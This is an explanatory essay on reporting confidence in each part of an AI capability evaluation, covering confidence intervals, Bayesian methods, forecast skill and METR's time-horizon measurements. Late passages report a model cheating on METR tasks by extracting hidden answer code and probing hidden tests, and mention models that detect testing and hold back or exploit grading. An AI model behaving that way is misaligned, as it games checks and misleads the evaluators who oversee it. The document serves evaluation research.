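# Stating and checking confidence in each part of an AI capability evaluation

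## The parts of an AI capability evaluation and why they deserve different trust

An AI capability evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of what an AI system can do, such as reason mathematically, analyze legal questions or break into computer networks. Evaluators give the system tasks, grade its output and add up the grades into a score. They may then conclude from the score that the system has a certain ability, that releasing it would or would not be dangerous, or that its successor will do better. Companies base release decisions partly on such conclusions, and governments increasingly want to see them.

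The parts of an AI capability evaluation deserve different levels of trust. Another team can repeat a count of solved tasks. A claim that the model could not carry out a real attack depends on that count, but also on how hard the testers tried and what they assumed about attackers, so rerunning the tasks cannot settle it. An evaluator can therefore state its confidence in each part separately, and others can try to check those statements.

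*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into seven parts: the target (which capability, and why test it), the task, the system under test, the inputs, the grading, the measurement and the analysis of results. It excludes studies of what happens once people use a system in the real world. The framework ends with the analysis of results, but developers usually go on to draw conclusions about danger and future models, and much of the uncertainty is in those conclusions.

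### Who runs evaluations and who reads them

Much of the testing takes place inside the companies that build the models (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026). Governments also run testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests before and after a model's release. The institute considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. Nine countries and the European Union work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose first best-practice document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

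In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they get access to unreleased models, source code and evaluation data. Access alone does not make a finding independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to encourage evaluators to share where their conclusions differ from each other's and from company staff's.

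Most outside readers see an evaluation's results in a model report, the document a developer publishes with a model (some companies call it a system card or model card). In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in how much these reports disclose about the tests behind the results.

The company also uses the same results in deciding whether to release the model. Signatories to the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (general-purpose AI) commit to sending the EU's AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. In the report, they have to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

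### Six layers of elements

An element is any part of an evaluation that can be right or wrong on its own. Elements fall into six layers, and the upper layers depend on the lower ones.

The bottom layer consists of the items, which are the individual questions or tasks, and the rules for grading them. An error in an answer key, for example, can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong even if the testers got the best out of the model and added up the marks properly. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but for open-ended ones many evaluators use a second language model with a marking guide, which introduces its own errors. The AI Security Institute calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where they can and to compare automatic grades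 with human ones on a representative sample.

The next part is the score. Even when the test items are good, testers can miscount, or they can run the model under settings they don't record, so that another team gets a different number. The public record on scores is poor, even though the score looks like the most solid part of an evaluation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test items). For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun, such as the limit on output length. Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these gaps may be due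 to chance, since the comparison ignores sampling variation, and some may reflect deliberate differences in set-up, but a reader can't tell which without the settings.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task) and computing budget. It fails when better tools would have produced a much higher score, even if the test items are fair and the score is counted correctly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory error. When a project called Naptime put different supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart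 think future systems may depend less on such add-ons, though they call this prediction very uncertain. Testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will also overstate what the model can do, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

The next part is the inference from score to capability, which fails when a correct, well-elicited score on puzzle-like tasks does not carry over to the real work they stand for. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions drawn from a test set can be expected to answer about 60% of further questions from that set. But attackers' problems don't come from a test set, and a real setting may be messier than the test or allow approaches the testers never thought of. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to write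 down beforehand whether a benchmark measures the capability directly, is related to it, or predicts some real-world outcome, since these three relations support claims of different strength.

The inference from capability to risk can be wrong even when the evaluator has described the capability correctly, for example because attackers lack something the model does not supply. Making this inference requires risk modelling, which means tracing step by step how a capability could lead to harm, who would cause it and what obstacles they would have to overcome. The AI Security Institute holds that nobody can translate evaluation results into risk assessments without it. The institute has also found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much a model would help in the others.

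The last part is predictions about future models. These can be wrong even if every statement about today's model is true, because a new training method may arrive or a rival team may find a better way to use tools. Developers often hope to see precursor abilities, weaker forms of a dangerous capability, in time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart call this hope poorly supported, since precursors may appear at the same time as the dangerous capability or too shortly before it. They conclude that current evaluations cannot reliably forecast specific capabilities. The AI Security Institute is less pessimistic. It wants evaluations to be predictive and suggests giving partial credit for incomplete solutions, to show a model's progress on a hard task before it first succeeds. Whether or not forecasts prove reliable, those that give a date are unusually easy to check afterwards.

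### An invented report

In this invented example, a developer has tested a new model's ability to attack computer systems and publishes a report with five parts.

| Element | What the invented report states | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Short-task score | The model solved 83 of 100 short cyber tasks. | Score |
| Long-task result | The model solved none of five very long tasks, each of which would take a specialist several weeks. | Score |
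| Elicitation claim | The testers' prompts, tools and computing budget were adequate to draw out the model's best performance. | Elicitation |
| Defended-network claim | The model cannot attack a defended network unaided. | Inference from score to capability |
| Six-month prediction | Within six months, the developer's next model will solve at least one of the five very long tasks. | Prediction |

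From these the developer draws one overall verdict, an inference from capability to risk: the model's cyber risk is low enough for release.

The short-task score has the most data behind it but supports the verdict least. If anything, it counts against the verdict, since a model that solves 83 of 100 attack tasks is evidently good at some of the work. The defended-network claim depends instead on the long-task result, from five attempts, and on the elicitation claim, which no score measures. If the testers gave the model too little computing time, all five failures might reflect that limit more than the model's ability. A reader who sees "83 of 100" near the top of the page and a firm verdict at the bottom could easily assume the verdict is as precise as the score.

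### Confidence in each element, or one verdict

A confidence statement gives the evaluator's degree of trust in one element, in words, grades or a probability. Element-level confidence reporting attaches such a statement to each element that a conclusion depends on. In the invented report, the evaluator might have high confidence in the short-task score and moderate confidence in the elicitation claim, and give the six-month prediction a probability of 60%. The evaluator might also give the long-task result a low-skill flag, which marks an element that adds little to what a simple baseline would have predicted.

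An overall verdict reduces all this to a phrase such as "low risk". This is useful because someone has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision is usually yes or no. The policy officials whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed all wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical detail. But two evaluators can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons, and when a verdict given on its own turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell which part of the evaluation failed. If the evaluator states their confidence in each part separately, a critic who thinks the testers skimped on tools can dispute just the elicitation claim. Separate statements take the evaluator time to write, often just before a release. The evaluator may also be mistaken, or may write something other than what they believe.

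Evaluators already grade trust to some extent. The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into three tiers. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days, and the institute acknowledges that these have low accuracy and give low confidence that the results show the most advanced capabilities possible. It reserves meaningful conclusions for the second tier, which adds manual elicitation, and the most rigorous assessments for the third, which can take several weeks. The tiers distinguish between whole classes of tests, not between individual claims in a report.

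### Whether any standard requires it

"Element-level confidence reporting" is a descriptive label for a practice that has no settled name. No standard in force in December 2026 appears to require a confidence grade for every element.

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* comes closest to having legal weight. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to reporting all relevant evaluation results, how they elicited and scored the model, and their uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use it. They also estimate each systemic risk as a whole, and may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution. The code partly addresses weaknesses in the underlying evidence by requiring a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation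 and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. However, a developer can provide both the risk estimate and the safety margin without grading any individual part of the evaluation.

American guidance is voluntary and unfinished. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, was a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, and the July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still links to that draft. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is also a draft, with comments due by 6 October. The network's document excludes the interpretation of results, and therefore most of what the upper three layers contain. McCaslin and colleagues call for uncertainty measures for scores, but not for a grade for each element.

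The closest system in use is the Evaluation Cards platform, whose software attaches warnings to individual results, for instance when the settings needed to rerun an evaluation are missing. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no letter grades or pass marks. The warnings come from gaps and mismatches in the published records, so they don't include the evaluator's judgement of how far to trust the result.

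Two proposals from 2026 go further. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which covers models that recognise when they are being tested, proposes a report that puts each original claim beside a narrower one, with the evidence for narrowing it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a template for tests in which attackers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and failed. Its "claim licensed" field records the strongest claim that the test's design supports. In the same paper's preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, only one harm rate came with exact counts of both harmful responses and trials.

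## Margins of error, probability and confidence

In an evaluation report, "confidence" can mean the statistical interval around a score, the probability that a claim is true, or how strong the evidence for that probability is. In the invented report, the developer might give the short-task score a 95% confidence interval. It might also estimate a 60% chance that its next model solves a very long task, and add that it has low confidence in this estimate because it has data from only two earlier models. Readers who mistake one of these meanings for another will trust the claim too much or too little.

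### What the interval around a score covers

A score of 83 out of 100 is also the example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The post gives the score a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, because the 100 questions are a sample from a larger supply of similar ones, and another sample might have been a little easier or harder.

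The textbook formula for the size of this sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For 83 out of 100 it gives 0.038, and adding and subtracting 1.96 times that amount gives an interval of 76% to 90%. The Canadian figures fit Wilson's formula, a refinement that works better for small samples and extreme scores. The choice of formula matters for the invented report's long-task result, no successes in five attempts. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0% to 43%, while the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if five failures had proved that the model never succeeds.

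The "95%" describes how often the method works. If evaluators drew many sets of 100 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on the whole supply of questions. ISED describes the interval more loosely, as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. But a second set's score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six, because the second set has its own sampling error.

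A rival model with 87 correct answers would have an interval of 79% to 92%. ISED warns that with this much overlap, there may be no statistical reason to call either model better. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) sets a rule that evaluators should declare a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious, because a direct comparison on the same questions can sometimes detect a difference between models whose intervals overlap slightly.

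The margin of error accounts only for sampling error. Suppose the answer key is wrong for five of the 100 tasks, and the model's correct solutions to them count as failures. The model should have scored 88% instead of 83%, and adding more tasks would not fix this. With 10,000 tasks and the same rate of key errors, the interval would shrink to between 82.3% and 83.7%, and the correct score of 88% would be well outside it.

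Weak elicitation can do more damage. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better supporting software produced a jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score that no interval around the first score would have indicated. An interval can reflect elicitation only if the testers run the model under several set-ups and include the differences in the calculation. If the test measures the wrong thing, such as knowledge of hacking terms instead of the ability to break in, the interval may be correct but apply to the wrong quantity.

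The ordinary interval also doesn't account for grading errors, so ISED wants evaluators to disclose how extensively humans checked a language-model judge's grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the status quo as either no measure of uncertainty or statistics computed directly from a judge's uncorrected scores.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

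Even sampling error depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to them.

Suppose the model in the invented report always solves the same 83 tasks and always fails the other 17. Its benchmark accuracy is then 83%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 89%, because a different set of tasks might have suited it better or worse. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark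 accuracy. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark is therefore not always a good reason to expect the same difference on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues also try generalized linear mixed models, which are established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. Such a model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. A simple version is log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d, where p is the chance that a system of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly. A system with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, which permits conclusions about questions outside the benchmark.

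The test used simulated data and results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Where the statistical model suited the data, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy close to the ordinary averages, with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the statistical model makes extra assumptions, and the evaluator can check only some of them against the data.

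Mixed models also show where the uncertainty comes from. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). On the table problems, results varied more from question to question, but repeated attempts at the same question were more consistent. Extra attempts at the same questions would therefore tighten the estimate of generalized accuracy less for the tables than for the fallacies, and adding new table problems would help more. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models, so evaluators should be wary of inferring expert ability from success on questions labelled "expert".

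*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also applies the technique to safety testing, using mixed models with a separate effect for each prompt because repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. But even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would not establish whether the invented report's claim about defended networks is true, because a real company's network is not one of the "similar" questions.

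### When there are only a few results

Five very long tasks are too few for most conventional statistics, and small samples are common because testing is expensive. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. As a rule of thumb, they say conventional tests need at least 20 to 30 data points per group. *HiBayES* is meant to work with fewer than 20.

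Evaluation results come in nested groups: repeated attempts at a task, tasks within a subject, and subjects within a wider domain. Estimating each group separately wastes information, while lumping them all together hides their differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards those of related groups, and moves it further when the group has little data of its own. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore lowers the estimate for another. The gain depends on the groups being related. If an analyst pooled the invented report's very long tasks with its 100 short ones and ignored task length, the 83 successes on the short tasks would raise the estimate for the long ones, perhaps wrongly.

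The framework is also Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior (a stated expectation about the success rate) and updates it with the results. This produces a probability for every range of success rates, so the analyst can go beyond an interval around a score and state the probability of a claim. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety threshold of 25% correct answers and ask whether 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% risky. An analyst can't judge this from the score alone when it is so close to the threshold, but can calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds 25%.

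For the five failures in the invented report, a prior that treats all success rates as equally plausible makes that probability 0.75⁶, or 18%. A prior centred on a success rate of about 10% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9) makes it 2%. With so few results, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues accept that choosing a prior gives the analyst some freedom, but they see an advantage in writing the assumption down. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a later method for small budgets, which produced estimates from five trials per task that tracked a reference based on 80.

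### How intelligence agencies and climate scientists separate the two

A carefully calculated probability may have a strong or a weak basis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires US intelligence analysts to state the likelihood of an event and, separately, their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Their confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and their understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

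The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar pair of scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and is based on both the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). The note tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, and distinguishes it from "statistical confidence", the kind in a confidence interval. Likelihood has its own terms, which don't mean the same as in ICD 203.

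| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

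The two systems also connect likelihood and confidence differently. Under ICD 203, an analyst can report a likelihood with low confidence. Under the IPCC note, authors should assign a likelihood to an event only when their confidence is "high" or "very high", and then they need not state the confidence. Where scientists understand a process poorly, authors describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to report separately on findings that depend on other findings. An AI evaluator could do the same for a risk verdict that depends on an elicitation claim.

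Analysts can define separate scales for likelihood and confidence and still mix them up. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examines the 2007 US estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, which carefully defined both terms at the front. The estimate's key judgements then used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable something was, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgement. Readers couldn't tell whether "unlikely" meant a 10% or a 40% chance, or whether the analysts had good information for either figure.

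### Confidence in a forecast

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction with a weather forecast. (A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.) A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. Such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, so she can add that she is 95% confident in this one. On this account, confidence is a property of the forecasting process and its rationale, separate from the forecast itself.

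Developers face a trade-off between the strength of a claim and their confidence in it. They may have little confidence in an argument that a system poses no cyber risk, but more confidence in a weaker claim that harm above a certain sum has at most a certain probability. Unlike the IPCC, Barrett and colleagues express confidence itself as a probability, so that they can combine the figures for many parts of a safety case.

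The weather analogy only partly separates probability from confidence. If forecasts of sun come true 95% of the time, then 95% is the probability of sun when sun is forecast. The two differ only when the forecast is itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun. A record of calibration (how well stated probabilities match what happens) would then help to show how far to trust the 70%, but few AI evaluators have a record as long as a weather forecaster's.

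An evaluator can have low confidence in a result even when its interval is narrow. A score from 10,000 cyber tasks may have a margin of error of one percentage point, but the evaluator may have little confidence in it because nobody has checked the answer key. If the key is sound, the evaluator may have low confidence only in the inference that the model could break into a real network. Evaluators therefore have to state which part of the evaluation their confidence applies to.

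Conversely, a probability of 50% can have an excellent basis. Anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, an evaluator who has watched a model solve a task in 50 of 100 attempts has good grounds for giving it a 50% chance of success on the next attempt, while one who has seen a single success in two attempts might state the same figure on almost no grounds. To prevent a 50% probability from being confused with ignorance, the IPCC note forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

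### Whether confidence is only another probability

In the 1980s, the philosopher Henry Kyburg and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a second layer of probability adds nothing (*Higher Order Probabilities* and *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, both put online in 2013). Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model's success rate is 80% or 20%. The probability of success on the next attempt is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. This average already includes the doubt about the rate, and it is all the evaluator needs for a single bet on the next attempt. Pearl adds that the model that produced a probability already contains the information about how accurate that probability is.

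Intelligence officers have raised a more practical objection. NIU (2024), a paper that the US National Intelligence University prepared in 2019 and the government later released, argues that the same factors determine both probability and confidence. As an example of nonsense, it gives a report that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, with low confidence in that judgement. It also notes that analysts appear to label most judgements "moderate", and that confusion persisted after the 2015 version of ICD 203.

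Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that readers can learn from a stated confidence level how far new evidence would move the estimate. Suppose the evaluator with 50 successes in 100 attempts and the evaluator with one success in two both started by treating all success rates as equally plausible, and each now sees the model succeed five times in a row. The first evaluator's estimate rises from 50% to 52%, while the second's rises from 50% to 78%. Someone deciding whether to release a model today or pay for another month of testing needs to know how much more results could change the estimate.

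This reply doesn't refute Kyburg and Pearl. The two evaluators' full probability models show the difference between them, as Pearl would expect. But a model report usually includes only the resulting figure, and a confidence statement gives the reader some of the missing information. The invasion example shows a limit, since extreme probabilities need strong evidence, so confidence can vary independently of probability mainly in the middle of the range.

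Readers learn little of this from a grade such as "moderate" alone. ODNI also asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change the uncertainty of their main judgements, and AI evaluators could do the same. For the six-month prediction, the evaluator could write "60%" and add that rerunning the very long tasks with ten times the computing budget might move the figure to anywhere between 35% and 85%.

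## Low skill: when part of an evaluation says little about capability

A figure can be precise and well supported but add nothing to what readers already knew. A forecaster in a desert who predicts a dry day every day will almost always be right, but so would anyone with the rainfall records. Weather forecasters therefore measure a forecast's skill, which is how much it improves on a simple baseline such as the historical average. Similarly, an AI test can be accurate but unhelpful if anyone who knew the previous model's results could have guessed the new ones.

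### Measuring skill

The usual formula is:

skill = 1 − (error of the element ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect element has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has negative skill. For probabilities, a common measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected error under this measure by stating the probability they actually believe.

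Suppose 20% of models have some dangerous capability. An evaluator who always states a probability of 20% is off by 0.8 for one model in five and by 0.2 for the other four, so the baseline mean squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Now suppose a test leads the evaluator to state 80% for every model that has the capability and 20% for every model that lacks it. Each statement is off by 0.2, so the mean squared error is 0.04 and the skill is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75.

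A weaker test might sort the models into two equal groups, with the capability present in 29% of one group and 11% of the other. If the evaluator states those percentages, the error is about 0.152 and the skill 0.05. The statements are perfectly calibrated, but the test barely separates models with the capability from those without it, so the evaluator should flag it as low-skill.

A test can also lose skill without changing. If 95% of models have the capability two years later, always stating 95% gives an error of 0.0475. The stronger test's error is still 0.04, so its skill falls from 0.75 to 0.16.

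Calculating skill this way requires many models whose true capabilities are known. Few evaluators have these, so a low-skill flag will usually be a judgement based on indirect signs.

### Which baseline to use

For AI, the baseline could be the previous model's result, a trend line through several models, or a general index of capability. Suppose the developer in the invented report uses the short-task score of 83% to predict the model's success rate on a fresh set of cyber tasks, and the actual rate is 85%. The score's squared error is 4, in squared percentage points. How much skill the score appears to have depends on which baseline's error this is compared with, though one case can't establish skill.

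| Baseline | Prediction | Squared error | Skill of the 83% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's score | 70% | 225 | 0.98 |
| Trend line | 82% | 9 | 0.56 |
| General capability index | 84% | 1 | −3 |

The previous model's result is an easy baseline to beat because AI models have been improving quickly. Almost any working test of a new model will beat it, so an evaluator who uses it will hardly ever flag anything.

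A trend line is harder to beat. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes using one to forecast time horizons, a measure from METR, the nonprofit evaluator where she works. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks the model is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after the model with that horizon. The trend implied a horizon of six to seven hours for Opus 4.6, but METR estimated about 12.

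The 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone could not show that the model was ahead of the trend. An evaluator using that trend as the baseline could reasonably flag the measurement as low skill. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally either, though she still concluded that her forecasts for the year had been too conservative.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, probably the best-known general index, combines results for about 165 models into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, doubles with every five points on the index. Anyone who knows a model's index score can therefore guess its horizon without running METR's tasks.

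An index is a poor guide to abilities that don't rise and fall together. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A new test of visual computer use could therefore add a good deal of information to the index, while another coding test might add very little. If the index already includes the test, the evaluator should also recalculate the index without it, because otherwise the comparison is partly circular.

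The trend line seems the fairest default baseline, because a reader can draw it before anyone tests the new model. A flag is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which baseline they used.

### Causes of low skill and their signs

Most AI evaluations average the right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that this treats every question as equally informative about capability. One alternative they take from educational testing gives each question a slip probability, the chance that someone with the necessary skills fails it, and a guess probability, the chance that someone without them passes. If both are 5%, a capable model passes 95% of the time and an incapable one 5%, so the result is very informative.

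Faulty items raise the slip probability. If a task's automatic grader rejects 90% of correct solutions, capable models pass only about 10% of the time, hardly more often than incapable ones. The evidence to report is the error rate people find when they inspect items by hand, along with how they chose those items.

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. It raises the guess probability, because a model can pass by remembering. An evaluator can report the difference between the model's scores on published items and on new, unpublished ones of similar difficulty. A higher score on the published items suggests contamination, and so does an answer containing details of the official solution that the model could not have worked out from the question.

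A benchmark is saturated when the leading models solve nearly all of it. Its items may be sound, but they no longer distinguish the leading models from one another. The evaluator can report how many items the best models still fail, and whether the differences between those models are larger than the margins of error. The same problem occurs when nearly every model fails. In the invented report, the model's failure at all five very long tasks adds little information if every earlier model failed them too.

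A suite can also have too few hard items even when its average score looks unremarkable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't, to bound its ability from both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR without a good upper limit. Signs of this problem include a lopsided interval, such as 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, and a small number of tasks at the level where the model begins to fail.

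A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, for example by holding back or looking for weaknesses in the grading. Evaluators can report how often the model's written reasoning refers to the test, and whether its results change when the set-up is more realistic. A low count is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, since it may do so without writing that down.

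Sometimes the only problem is that the tested model is old. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper's models were 10.45 index points behind the best model available at the time of testing. By the rule of thumb Naam reports, that gap is about two doublings of task length, or a fourfold difference. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a model with an index score, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates. Yet more than half of the papers' abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The sign to report here is the model's exact version and the date of the test.

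Weak elicitation can also make a score uninformative, though it mainly threatens claims that a capability is absent.

### METR's time horizons

The clearest low-skill flag in use is a notice on METR's time-horizon chart, although METR doesn't call it that. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and takes the time at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's time horizon. On 8 May 2026 METR added the notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The notice also covers any later model whose estimate is above 16 hours.

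The suite has few long tasks. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31 of 228. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling assumptions suggests that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

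In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

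| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate became so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

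METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. In effect, METR relied on the baseline instead of its own measurement. That is a sensible response to a low-skill element, and because METR explained it, readers know that the conclusion doesn't depend on the 11.3 hours. But a trend line can't show whether a model has departed from the trend, which is the main thing a safety evaluator would want to find out.

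METR has since turned to other kinds of task. In September, for what it called a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

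According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Harder tasks restore room for scores to rise, but a task on which every model scores zero can't distinguish between models until one of them succeeds.

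Testing models on longer tasks also doesn't show whether time horizons predict success at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete the company's own research tasks. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. A prediction based only on task length would miss that difference.

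Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on capability indexes and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

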